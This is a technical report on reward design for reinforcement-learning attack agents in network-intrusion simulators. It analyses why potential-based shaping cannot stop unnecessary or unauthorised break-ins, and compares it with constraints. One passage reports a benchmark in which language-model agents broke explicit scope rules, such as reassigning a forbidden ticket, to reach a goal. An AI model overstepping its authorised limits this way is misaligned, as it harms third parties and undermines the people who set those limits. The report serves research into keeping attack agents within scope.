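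### An attacker trained on a behaviour tree

Potteiger and colleagues extended this idea in CAGE Challenge 2. To study how defenders cope when attackers gain new abilities, they added a denial-of-service attack, which floods a machine with traffic until its services stop working, and a stealthy exploit. The defender's monitoring detects the stealthy exploit 10 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary exploit. No one knew the best way to use the new actions, so the attacker had to learn it.

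Their reward function is a behaviour tree, a structure from robotics that breaks a task down into subtasks. Each part of the tree returns a status of running, success or failure. A sequence node runs its parts in order, starting each only after the previous one succeeds, and a parallel node runs several parts at once. The lowest parts of a reward behaviour tree are small reward machines, and the reward for a step is the sum of the rewards from all the parts that ran.

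The attacker's tree has four stages:

- flood at least k machines, in order to distract the defender
- get from the user subnet to an enterprise server
- get from the enterprise subnet to the operational server
- keep disrupting the operational server.

In scenarios that include flooding, k is 3, out of 13 machines. In the others, k is 0, which removes the first stage. The tree gives one reward when a part changes state and another while the part remains successful, but Potteiger and colleagues do not report the values.

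The tree replaces the simulator's attacker reward during training. Its top level is a sequence, so an attacker that goes directly to the operational server earns nothing for that until it has flooded three machines. The agent therefore effectively has to flood them, even if it would disrupt the target for longer without doing so.

The stage is also likely to affect machines that are not the target, because an attacker cannot scan from a machine or advance its attack on it while flooding it. The most convenient machines to flood are therefore those the attacker does not need. Flooding is different from compromising, but it raises the same question of harm to these machines.

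Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers against two strong defenders. CardiffUni won the original competition by training one policy for each scripted attacker and choosing between them. KEEP is a more recent agent that uses a neural network designed to handle different network layouts. A baseline attacker learned from the simulator's original reward, and two others learned from the tree, one of which also received the current stage as an input. The researchers trained each attacker four times and selected the best policy. Each figure below is the share of an episode's steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

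| Defender | New attacker actions | Original reward | Tree reward | Tree reward with stage as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | None | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | Flooding | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| CardiffUni | Stealthy exploit | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CardiffUni | Both | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | Flooding | 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| KEEP | Stealthy exploit | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
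| KEEP | Both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two scripted attackers scored 0 throughout. The tree helped in every case except against KEEP without new actions, where no attacker succeeded. Much of the improvement does not depend on flooding. With only the stealthy exploit, the tree has no flooding stage, but the attacker's share against CardiffUni still rose from 0.07 to 0.72.

Potteiger and colleagues report that all the learned attackers, including the baseline, reduced the defender's reward significantly more than the scripted ones did. They attribute the baseline's low success to a reward that doesn't explicitly include progress towards the objective. Its rewards for holding hosts may also have contributed. An attacker that holds all three enterprise servers earns 3 per turn without ever touching the operational server, so it can learn to keep collecting that reward without reaching its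 target.

The study does not report how many machines the attackers compromised, so it cannot confirm this explanation or show whether the tree led to unnecessary break-ins. The defender's rewards offer only an ambiguous hint. Against the attacker that used the tree with the stage as an input, KEEP's average reward was −757.5 when the attacker had only the stealthy exploit and −894.1 when it could also flood. Yet the share of steps with successful disruption fell from 0.71 in the first case to 0.63 in the second. The attacker may have held more machines, the defender may have restored more of them, or the penalty for disruption may have continued while the attacker was doing something else. A count of compromised machines at the end of each episode would help distinguish these explanations.

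### Instrumental and collateral stages

A stage is instrumental if completing it increases the attacker's expected return under the base reward, and collateral if it does not. This applies the test for a goal-irrelevant compromise to stages. Reaching an enterprise server in CAGE 2 is clearly instrumental, because the route to the operational server runs through the enterprise subnet. The tree requires the attacker to take only one of the three enterprise servers to complete the stage.

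Flooding is harder to classify because its only benefit is its effect on the defender. Suppose the only base reward is 10 for each turn of disruption. Flooding three machines delays the rest of the attack by three turns, so it is instrumental only if distracting the defender adds more than three turns of disruption on average.

Adding flooding to the scenario had different effects against the two defenders. Against KEEP, the tree attacker without the stealthy exploit went from 0 to about 43 per cent of steps, or about 43 extra turns in a 100-turn episode, far more than the three needed. Against CardiffUni, the share fell from 66 to 61 per cent for the attacker that received the stage as an input and from 65 to 58 per cent for the other one. When the stealthy exploit was available, adding flooding lowered the share in three of the four comparisons. Diversion may matter less when the defender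 seldom notices the break-ins.

This evidence is weak because the scenarios differ in both the attacker's actions and its reward. The attacker's complete failure against KEEP without new actions could also reflect a training problem rather than a strong defence. A cleaner experiment would leave flooding available but set k to 0. If the attacker still flooded machines, that would suggest flooding helps it disrupt the target. If it stopped flooding and disrupted the target just as often, the earlier flooding would have been collateral damage that the reward function encouraged.

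Whether completing a stage helps the attacker can also change as the defender learns. After Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against the tree attackers, the attackers' share fell to 0 in both scenarios with flooding. Flooding three machines then gained them nothing, but the tree would still have rewarded it.

### Potentials over the machine's states

Designers can keep the guidance that stages provide without rewarding them permanently. In 2022, Toro Icarte and co-authors proposed computing a potential over the reward machine's own states. The machine has few states, so a designer can work out the value of each one exactly by treating the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can cause any transition in a single step:

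v(u) = max [reward for the transition + γ v(u′)]

Here u is the machine's current state, u′ is the next one, and the maximum is over the possible transitions. Final states have a value of 0. Using v as the potential gives the shaping reward γv(u′) − v(u).

Suppose a reward machine has one state each for the user subnet, the enterprise subnet and the operational server, and gives a reward of 100 only when the agent disrupts the server and the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of the three states are 98.01, 99 and 100. Using these values as potentials, the total reward is 0 for a step that completes a stage and about −1 for any other step. Breaking into a host the attack doesn't need leaves the machine in the same state, so it also has a reward of about −1.

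The theorem applies if the state includes both the network and the machine, and if the potential is zero when the episode ends. The labels come from the agent's own observations and actions, so the potential does not reveal hidden facts about the network. But all network states within a stage have the same potential, so if an agent needs 40 steps to get from one subnet to the next, the potential does not indicate which of those steps helped.

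This shaping preserves the optimal policies for the existing reward. If Potteiger and colleagues added such a potential to their tree, the attacker would still have to flood three machines before it could earn anything for reaching the target. To change that, the designer would have to keep only the reward for disrupting the operational server as the base reward and use the other stages only in the potential.

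For example, the potential could be 10 for each flooded machine, up to three, and the base reward could be 10 per turn of disruption. Without discounting, an attacker that floods three machines receives 30 early on and loses 30 at the end. Flooding also takes three turns, which an attacker that goes directly to the operational server could spend on disruption, so flooding is optimal only if it adds more than three turns of disruption.

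A potential based on the number of machines currently flooded also prevents the attacker from earning rewards by repeatedly starting and stopping floods, because stopping a flood deducts the 10 that starting it added.

In the final stage, the reward for remaining successful is given for continued disruption, which is the objective, so it belongs in the base reward. If the agent also receives it on every turn in the flooding parts of the tree, it is a reward for holding flooded machines, and the designer has to remove it from those parts because adding a potential would not cancel it.

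The same separation would work for the original CAGE 2 reward if the designer kept the 10 per turn for disruption and replaced the 0.1 and 1 for held machines with a potential. Without a defender, the seven unneeded machines would then add nothing to the attacker's return. Taking them once the disruption is in place would not lower the return either, since the attacker's reward includes no penalty for actions.

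## Why a potential cannot forbid unnecessary compromise

Replacing a host bounty or a holding reward with a potential removes the incentive that the reward created. It is tempting to conclude that potential-based shaping protects a network against unnecessary break-ins. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

- The intermediate rewards are potential-based, and the potential is zero when the episode ends.
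- Rewards of this kind leave the set of optimal policies unchanged.
- No optimal policy for the base reward includes an unnecessary break-in.
- The trained agent follows an optimal policy.

A designer can ensure that shaping rewards are potential-based, a form that Ng and colleagues proved preserves the optimal policies. Trained agents often fall short of an optimal policy, but if an agent does reach one, the base reward determines whether it breaks into hosts unnecessarily. An unnecessary break-in can be optimal if the base reward doesn't penalize extra break-ins, if it rewards the agent for every host, or if the best route runs through a host that the agent has no permission to attack. A potential cannot correct any of these faults, because the agent later recovers any reward that the potential takes away.

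### A penalty that the agent gets back

Suppose the designer of the three-host network wants to keep the agent out of the bystander B, and sets Φ to −20 whenever the agent holds B and to 0 in every other state. Entering B then brings a reward of −3 + 0.99 × (−20) = −22.8 instead of −3, but the agent recovers this penalty when it takes T, because that ends the episode and returns the potential to 0. An agent that holds B therefore receives 97 + 20 = 117 for taking T instead of 97.

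| Route | First action | Second action | Third action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then T | −3 | 0.99 × 97 = 96.03 | none | 93.03 |
| A, then B, then T | −3 | 0.99 × (−22.8) = −22.57 | 0.9801 × 117 = 114.67 | 89.10 |

Both returns are the same as under the goal-only reward. The terminal repayment that takes back a bounty refunds a penalty here. The penalty also doesn't make holding B for longer any better or worse for the agent, because each extra step adds 0.20, which exactly offsets the delay in the refund. A larger penalty doesn't change the returns either. With Φ at −1,000, entering B gives a reward of −993 and taking T gives 1,097, and the detour still returns 89.10. (These and the other calculations on invented networks are original.)

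The penalty may still help in training because it gives the agent an immediate signal that B is a poor choice, but it cannot make an optimal break-in suboptimal.

A mistake in the code can make such a penalty permanent. If the final state keeps the potential of −20, the detour's return is only 69.69. With a positive potential, the same mistake made the detour optimal. Here it produces the behaviour the designer wanted, but only because the agent never recovers the penalty. A designer who wants that penalty should put it in the base reward, where a colleague who later corrects the final potential will not remove it by accident.

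The penalty still cancels if the potential is attached to attacking B instead of to holding B. Wiewiora and co-authors extended potentials to pairs of states and actions in 2003. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the guarantee then requires the agent to add the potential back before it compares actions. Suppose the potential is 20 for attacking B from A and 0 for everything else. Shaping lowers the value of attacking B from 93.03 to 73.03, and adding the potential back restores it to 93.03.

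Other methods aim to convert any reward into one that preserves the optimal policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from the reward during training, and claimed that the optimal policy would not change if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this claim is false and derived a correction that preserves the optimal policy, but with this correction, good advice no longer sped up learning in their experiments. Their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES and two similar methods as generally adaptable ways to make a shaping reward preserve the optimal policy, provided some assumptions hold.

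If a designer gave the rule "do not enter B" to a method of this kind and the method worked as intended, the rule would not constrain the trained agent. These methods are meant for advice, which the agent should be able to learn to ignore because it may be wrong. A prohibition has to hold even when breaking it would earn the agent more reward.

### Break-ins that cost nothing

Under the goal-only reward, the direct route's return was 3.93 higher than that of the detour through B, entirely because of the exploit's action cost and the delay. Without action costs or discounting, both routes return 100, so both are optimal. With a potential of −20 for holding B, the detour's rewards are 0, −20 and 120, which still add up to 100.

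The theorem preserves the whole set of optimal policies, so if a policy that breaks into B was optimal before shaping, it is still optimal afterwards. Which of the tied policies an agent learns depends on factors other than the reward, such as which actions it tried first. Some agents deliberately choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues consider a policy that gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its value, and prove that potential-based shaping leaves this policy unchanged too. If attacking B and attacking T are the only available actions and have equal value, an agent with this policy attacks B half the time, whatever the potential.

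A tie in this network requires both conditions, because either an action cost or discounting is enough to make the direct route better.

However, discounting does not break ties in an episode that continues after the agent has reached its goal, because further actions can no longer delay the goal. If the attacker in CAGE Challenge 2 earned reward only for the disruption, compromising the seven unneeded machines or leaving them alone would be such a tie.

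Adding a small penalty for each exploit to the base reward solves this problem. In the three-host network, even a penalty of 0.01 makes the direct route the only optimal one. The penalty shrinks the set of optimal policies, which a potential cannot do.

### A base reward that pays for every host

In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) train network defenders against an attacker that spreads ransomware. They define the attacker's utility as the number of machines it has compromised minus the cost of its actions. The attacker can end the game at any time and receive this utility. In their experiments, the attacker wins by controlling more than 80 per cent of the network's 50 machines, which means at least 41. Winning earns 5,000, and no action costs more than 6.

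Galinkin and colleagues assume that a ransomware attacker wants as many machines as possible, so breaking into 41 machines is part of this attacker's task. Spreading is also part of the task in simulators whose goal is ownership.

The difficulty arises if someone uses a similar reward for a penetration test whose client cares only about T. Suppose the base reward for the three-host network includes the bounty of 5 per non-target host that made the detour optimal. Adding the potential of −20 for holding B leaves the returns of both routes unchanged, and any other potential shifts both by the same amount. The detour therefore remains optimal, by the same theorem that kept the direct route optimal before.

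A potential cannot forbid unnecessary compromise because potential-based shaping is optimality-preserving. Jenner and colleagues define a shaping reward as optimality-preserving if adding it to any reward function leaves that function's optimal policies unchanged. The definition covers reward functions that describe the task badly.

A designer can make a host bounty satisfy the theorem just by calling it part of the base reward. The bounty then no longer counts as shaping, though the program and the agent's behaviour stay the same. The guarantee holds, but it only preserves a policy of compromising hosts the agent does not need.

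### A useful host outside the scope

If actions are penalised, a goal-only reward excludes compromises that do not help reach the goal, but it does not exclude unauthorised ones. Suppose an agent can reach T by a short route through X, a supplier's out-of-scope server, or by an authorised route through three in-scope hosts in turn. Every exploit has a penalty of 3, the reward for T is 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, as before.

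| Route | Exploits | Goal-only reward | Potential of −20 for holding X | Charge of 8 for entering X, not refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through X | 2 | 93.03 | 93.03 | 85.03 |
| Authorised | 4 | 85.21 | 85.21 | 85.21 |

Entering X raises the agent's best future return from 93.03 to 97, so compromising X is relevant to the goal. The optimal policy under the goal-only reward enters X, and potential-based shaping keeps that policy optimal. Only a penalty that the agent does not later recover changes the choice, and if the penalty applies on entering X, it must exceed 93.03 − 85.21 = 7.82.

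That threshold depends on the network. If the authorised route took ten exploits, it would return 62.67 and the charge would have to exceed 30.36. If there were no authorised route, the agent's alternative to X would be giving up for a return of 0, and the charge would have to exceed 93.03. A charge of 20, chosen for the four-exploit route, would therefore be too low to stop the agent trespassing in either of these networks.

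*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested how language-model agents behave when no authorised route exists. In each of its 30 security tasks, the agent can recover a secret code only by doing something its instructions forbid. In one, the code is in a helpdesk ticket that the agent can read only after reassigning the ticket to itself, but its instructions tell it not to change who owns a ticket. An agent that produces the code must have broken the rule, but one that fails may have broken it too, so an automated judge read the record of every unsuccessful attempt.

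The eight models produced the code in between 4.4 and 32.2 per cent of attempts under a stated scope. The judge found another 331 violations. Caldwell and colleagues checked the judge and found that its only errors were false alarms. From the code and the judge's findings together, they estimate that the models went out of scope in 13 to 66 per cent of attempts. They treat these rates as an upper bound on how often the agents would go out of scope if an authorised route to the same goal existed.

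The experiment shows that the pull of a useful but forbidden step is a practical problem even for agents that have been told the limit, although it did not involve potentials and so does not test shaping theory. The most capable models did not always break scope most often. Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate without a scope was 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and it stayed within a stated scope 35.6 points more often.

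### Limits as constraints

Instead of choosing a charge, a designer can state the limit as a constraint. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function C and a threshold d to the usual model. The task is to maximise

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

among the policies for which

E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

where Rₜ and Cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set C to 1 when the agent violates a safety requirement and to 0 otherwise.

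If C is 1 for entering X and the threshold d is 0, the best policy that meets the constraint takes the authorised route and returns 85.21. It takes that route however much T is worth. Where there is no authorised route, the agent gives up. This behaviour requires d to be exactly 0. If d is 0.1, the optimal policy goes through X in one episode out of ten, the most the constraint allows, which raises its average return to 85.99.

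Berducci and Grosu combine constraints with shaping. Their running example is a cart that must carry a balanced pole past a hanging obstacle to a target. They rank the requirements in three classes: safety (the pole must not fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay on its track), then reaching the target, then comfort (keeping the pole nearly upright as often as possible). The cart has to tilt the pole to get past the obstacle, so it must give up some comfort to reach the target. They turn the safety requirements into constraints and put only the target and comfort requirements into the potential.

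Shaping does not change the costs, so the same policies satisfy the constraint, and it lowers the return of each of them by the same amount. An optimal policy for the shaped problem is therefore also optimal for the original one. The method in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), which Berducci and Grosu later built on, constructs one potential from all three classes. The safety part of such a potential can help an agent learn safe behaviour sooner, but it cannot make safe behaviour optimal. The base reward or a rule that ends the episode has to do that.

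Berducci and Grosu describe two ways to train under constraints. In the first, an agent whose costs exceed the threshold enters a state where it repeatedly receives a large penalty. The second maximises the expected return minus λ times the expected cost, and adjusts λ during training. In the example with X, λ is the penalty for entering X. Training has to raise it above 7.82 if the authorised route takes four exploits, and above 93.03 if there is no authorised route, so the algorithm searches for a value that the designer would otherwise have to guess.

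A constraint only works if the simulator can detect a violation. This is easy when the scope is a list of addresses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the agent's prompt lists the permitted address ranges on a university's computer science networks and forbids access to any others. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid exploits that would disrupt normal use of the network, but checking addresses cannot show whether an exploit does that. For rules about conduct, Caldwell and colleagues needed a judge that read the agent's whole record, calibrated on 100 such records that human experts had labelled call by call.

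### Is the guarantee still useful?

One could object that the theorem is then of little use. The right base reward and constraints already make unnecessary break-ins suboptimal, and the theorem does not help a designer who has written the wrong ones.

The theorem separates defining the task from guiding learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues describe the hope that engineers can express the intended behaviour in simple task rewards and use potentials only to speed up learning. For attack agents, this means that a mistake in the potential cannot cancel a limit on host compromise set by the task reward.

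Suppose the base reward includes a penalty of 20 for entering X, so the route through X returns 73.03 and the authorised route returns 85.21. If another designer later gives X a potential of 50 because hosts next to T are promising, the route through X still returns 73.03. If the designer instead added a one-time reward of more than 12.18 for taking X, that route would become optimal again.

Some evidence from robotics suggests that the separation helps in practice. Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, giving it the same guidance either as direct rewards or as potentials. Potentials sped up learning only marginally, but they made the results much less sensitive to the weight of each term, so the rewards were easier to tune. A host bounty, by contrast, has to stay below a break-even value that few designers can compute.

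Jeon and colleagues also found that discounting in the shaping term made learning unstable, so they left it out of that term but still discounted the agent's returns. They acknowledged that this technically sacrifices policy invariance. In an attack simulator, the same change would mean taking back bounties without applying the discount factor, which can reward delay.

### Who decides what the base reward is

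The theorem takes the base reward as given. In a real test, the owner of the network decides what the tester should find out and which systems the tester may attack. In the university test, the agent's instructions were to find, exploit and log all the vulnerabilities it could within the scope. Under those instructions, a bystander like B is worth attacking if it is in scope. A client who asks only whether an intruder could reach T is setting a different task, even on the same network.

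In simulators, the designer usually decides alone, and often without saying so, whether a reward is part of the task or a hint about how to complete it. The expert estimates behind the rewards in *Mind the Gap*, for example, do not settle this question for the 100 given for information about the target. A designer can decide by asking whether the reward would still make sense for an agent that already knew the best policy. If the client wants a report on the services the target runs, the reward would still make sense, and the 100 belongs in the base reward. If the information matters only as a step towards compromising the target, the 100 should become a potential.

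Researchers who train defenders have no client to ask, and they choose which attacker to defend against. Galinkin and colleagues note that an attacker's objectives depend on its type, since one criminal may want ransom and another private data. Their reward suits the attacker who wants ransom. An attacker trained on it would be a poor tool for testing a real network, where someone has to pay for each extra machine it breaks into.

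Caldwell and colleagues point out that an out-of-bounds action harms a third party, not the agent's developer. For hosts outside the scope, that party may not be the client either. This is a reason to prefer a constraint to a penalty when the limit is about permission. With a penalty of 20 for entering the supplier's server, the agent can still gain by entering if the target is valuable enough. Penalties are better suited to harms that the owner has agreed to accept in moderation, such as noisy scans or a brief interruption of service.

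## Agents that stop short of the optimal policy

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but training usually ends with a policy that is good but not optimal. Shaping also preserves the ranking of the suboptimal policies, but this does not determine which of them an agent learns. A potential that counts compromised hosts leaves the best attack unchanged but still steers the agent towards break-ins early in training. In the three-host network, an agent that takes the detour through B in every episode loses only 3.93 of a possible 93.03, so it may never learn to avoid the detour.

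### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Many reinforcement-learning agents keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, corrects one entry of the table after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

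Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same sequence of steps, their tables change by the same amount at every step.

The proof is by induction. Before the first step, neither table has changed. Suppose the two tables have changed equally up to some step, so that every entry in the unshaped agent's table is still higher by Φ of its state. On the next step, the shaped agent's correction includes the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The unshaped agent receives no such reward, but its estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to its correction, and its old estimate, which the correction subtracts, is higher by Φ(s). The two corrections are therefore equal, so the tables have still changed equally after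 the step.

The agents also choose actions in the same way. In each state, the unshaped agent's estimates are all higher by the same amount, so the differences between actions are identical, and the common rules for choosing actions depend only on those differences. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, an ε-greedy agent does the same but picks a random action a small share of the time, and softmax gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its estimate. For problems small enough for a table, Wiewiora advises putting the potential into the starting values and leaving the reward unchanged.

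A potential is therefore a set of first guesses at the values of actions, which the agent corrects only for actions it tries. Wiewiora warns that the time an agent takes to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if these guesses are below the true values. If they are above the true values and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially.

### How a learner gets stuck on the detour

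Suppose the potential in the three-host network is 5 for each compromised host other than T, and zero at the end of the episode. A greedy Q-learning agent starts with a table of zeros and a learning rate of 0.1. By Wiewiora's result, it behaves like an unshaped agent whose initial estimates are 5 for both actions at A (taking T and taking B), and 10 for taking T once it holds A and B.

When the agent first visits A, its estimates for the two actions are tied at 5. If it happens to take B, the update target is −3 + 0.99 × 10 = 6.9, which raises the estimate for B to 5.19. The estimate for T is still 5, so the agent takes B in every later episode. It settles on a return of 89.10 without ever trying the direct route.

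The table gives the results for other potentials when the agent tries B first. These and the other calculations on the three-host network are original to this report.

| Potential | First estimate for T and B | Estimate for B after one try | What the greedy agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.30 | Takes T directly from then on |
| 5 per host | 5 | 5.19 | Takes B in every episode |
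| 200 per host | 200 | 219.30 | Takes B 60 times in all, then never again |
| True value of each state | 97 | 96.60 | Takes T directly from then on |

With a potential of 5 per host, an agent that tries T first keeps to the direct route, so about half of all such agents would get stuck on the detour. Without shaping, none would. With an absurdly high potential of 200 per host, the estimate for B rises to about 256 over the first six tries, because the estimate for taking T afterwards starts at 400. Both estimates then fall as the agent keeps taking the detour, so it eventually tries both routes and learns the right one, after 60 unnecessary break-ins. B has no advantage in the true values, because holding it doesn't improve the agent's prospects.

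Most agents explore, which eventually corrects the mistake. If the agent that settled on B with a potential of 5 picks a random action 5 per cent of the time and has two actions to choose from at A, it tries T in 2.5 per cent of episodes. Each try moves its estimate for T a tenth of the way towards 97, so it would take the agent 30 tries, or about 1,200 episodes, for that estimate to pass the 93.03 it has learned to expect from B. With 50 actions at A, it would take about 30,000 episodes.

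More exploration does not correct the detour when the host bounty is 5, because the true value of taking B is then 98.03, compared with 97 for T.

The small loss also makes the detour hard to notice. An agent that always breaks into B has the same average return as one that never breaks into B but gives up after A in 4.1 per cent of episodes. A designer who stops training once the agent reaches 95 per cent of the best return (88.38) would accept an agent that takes the detour.

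Agents that keep some randomness sometimes break into B even if their estimates are perfect. Softmax has a temperature, measured in units of reward, that controls how random the choice is. With correct estimates for both actions, an agent at A would break into B 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10 and 2 per cent at a temperature of 1.

### Choosing a potential that speeds up learning

Müller and Kudenko worked out when a first try makes an action look better. If all estimates start at the same value, the estimate for an action rises only if

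shaped reward > (1 − γ) × starting estimate

The shaped reward is meant to encourage the agent to repeat steps that lead to a higher potential, and no others. With starting estimates of zero and a potential of b per host, the shaped reward for breaking into B from A is −3 + 0.98b, so any b above 3.06 encourages the agent to repeat the break-in. As the agent collects hosts, the discount lowers the shaping reward for the next one. With b = 5, shaping still encourages the agent to repeat each new break-in until it holds 39 non-target hosts.

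The same effect eventually discourages useful break-ins. Once the agent holds more than 99 hosts, the shaping reward for another is negative whatever the value of b, even if that host is the pivot it needs. Müller and Kudenko describe this as a general limit of continuous potentials, where small improvements bring negative rewards if the potential is already high. They use exponentially growing potentials instead. For a host count, that would keep the rewards positive but reward each new host more than the last, which is undesirable if most hosts are irrelevant.

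Even with the best potential, an agent can fail to learn if its starting estimates are wrong. Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents to cross a 25 × 25 grid, with the true value of each state as the potential. Agents that started with estimates of −1 or 1 did not learn the route within 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned fast but took much longer to become stable, and a starting estimate of 0.01 fixed this.

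To fix a mismatch, they shift the potential of every non-final state by a constant, so that the shaping rewards offset both the starting estimates and the usual reward per step. In a second grid experiment, they tried several shifts with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting estimate.

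They also tested deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network instead of a table, with ten training runs per setting. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out, and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential was the car's speed, an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down to change direction. Agents solved the task reliably only with no shift or with a shift that added 1 to the reward per step, and they did best with that shift, as the theory predicted. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, shifts that raised the reward per step ruined performance, while the others sped up learning.

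In an attack simulator, such a shift can encourage an agent to give up early. If every action costs 1 and γ is 0.99, offsetting the cost requires a potential 100 lower in every non-final state. The potential returns to zero when the episode ends, so the agent receives an extra 100 even if it has just given up. The best policy doesn't change, because every episode includes the same discounted adjustment, but an inexperienced agent sees a large reward for quitting immediately. Müller and Kudenko saw a version of this in the grid with a reward of −1 per step. Some of their five runs got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

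A designer can also use a potential that doesn't count hosts. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. This potential favours compromising a bystander only if the agent already overestimates the value of doing so. In 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting and 10 million steps per run, η of about 2 gave the best overall results. The nonzero values tested ranged from 0.5 to 10, but the proof that learning converges requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at a discount factor γ of 0.99.

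In their humanoid-robot experiment, Jeon and colleagues also measured how consistently agents learn with each form of reward. They guided the robot's posture either with direct rewards at every step, like a holding reward for compromised hosts, or with potentials. They trained the robot ten times with each form and ten times with neither, then compared the results on the base rewards alone. Performance was similar in all three cases, but the variance between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with neither.

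One posture term rewarded a body height of 0.60 metres. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct reward and 0.639 metres with the potential, so the potential guided learning without holding the robot to the specified height. When Jeon and colleagues raised the weights of the direct rewards to as much as ten times their tuned values, the robot pursued posture at the expense of running.

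Similarly, rewarding the number of compromised hosts directly would probably lead the agent to compromise more of them as the reward's weight rises, while using that number as a potential would probably keep it closer to what the task needs. The experiment cannot confirm this for attack agents.

### Making an arbitrary bonus safe

Some methods try to convert any bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policy. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' method, the potential learns from the negative of the bonus, so that once it has settled,

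Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = bonus, so the shaping reward equals the designer's bonus but still has the form of a difference in potential.

The method fails because the agent adds back only the starting potential, which is zero, before it compares actions. Behboudian and colleagues proved that it has to add back the current potential. With a bounty of 5 for B, the learned potential at A is −5 for taking B and 0 for taking T. The shaped values are 98.03 for B and 97 for T, so an agent that adds back zero takes the detour. Adding the current potential changes the values to 93.03 for B and 97 for T, and the agent goes straight to T.

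Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a grid of four squares with misleading advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the corrected method learned the shortest route, but agents using the original method did not, even when they started with more exploration. However, when the advice was good, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the potential becomes more negative during learning, so the amount added back is lower than the amount used in the earlier shaping reward, which discourages the recommended actions.

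Their alternative, PIES, keeps separate estimates for the base reward and for the advice. The agent chooses actions by the sum of the two, and the weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0 during training. In the small grid, PIES agents found the best route despite bad advice. With good advice, they learned faster than unadvised agents in a 20 × 20 grid and in Cart Pole.

Behboudian and colleagues chose the speed of the fade to suit the advice. In the small grid, the weight reached zero after 5 episodes for bad advice and after 50 for good advice. A designer of an attack simulator may not know whether a host bounty is good or bad advice. The agent's estimates for routes it seldom tried can also remain wrong after the fade, as they did for the direct route to T.

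Other methods deduct the agent's bonuses later. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) deducts them all at the last step. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction has to be larger than the original bonus. If the agent receives a bounty of 5 and the episode ends 490 steps later, the deduction is 5/0.99⁴⁹⁰, or about 688. An ordinary potential would deduct 0.05 on each step in between and only 5 at the end. The discounted totals are the same, but under PBIM the agent has to learn from a single very large penalty. In StochNASim, this would happen mainly early in training, because trained agents finish so quickly that the deduction would be at most about 6.

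Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose a shorter delay. With a delay of one step, a bounty of 5 is followed by a deduction of 5.05 on the next step. With no delay, GRM adds no shaping, and with a delay as long as the episode, it is the same as PBIM.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* compares these methods in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rarely scores any points without a bonus for exploring. The baseline agent received an unmodified bonus for unfamiliar situations. PBIM agents never scored, although the paper reports only single runs of them. Even with a delay of one step, its best setting, GRM did significantly worse than the baseline over ten runs of each version. Over 20 runs, the PIES agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

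ADOPS, the paper's own method, keeps separate estimates of the returns from the base reward and from the bonus. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would reverse a preference that the base reward implies, and doesn't require the bonus to cancel. In the three-host network with a bounty of 5 for B, if the agent currently goes straight to T, ADOPS cuts the bounty to just under the break-even value of 3.97. If the agent currently takes the detour, ADOPS instead raises the reward for T by 1.03, which only makes the two routes equal at 98.03.

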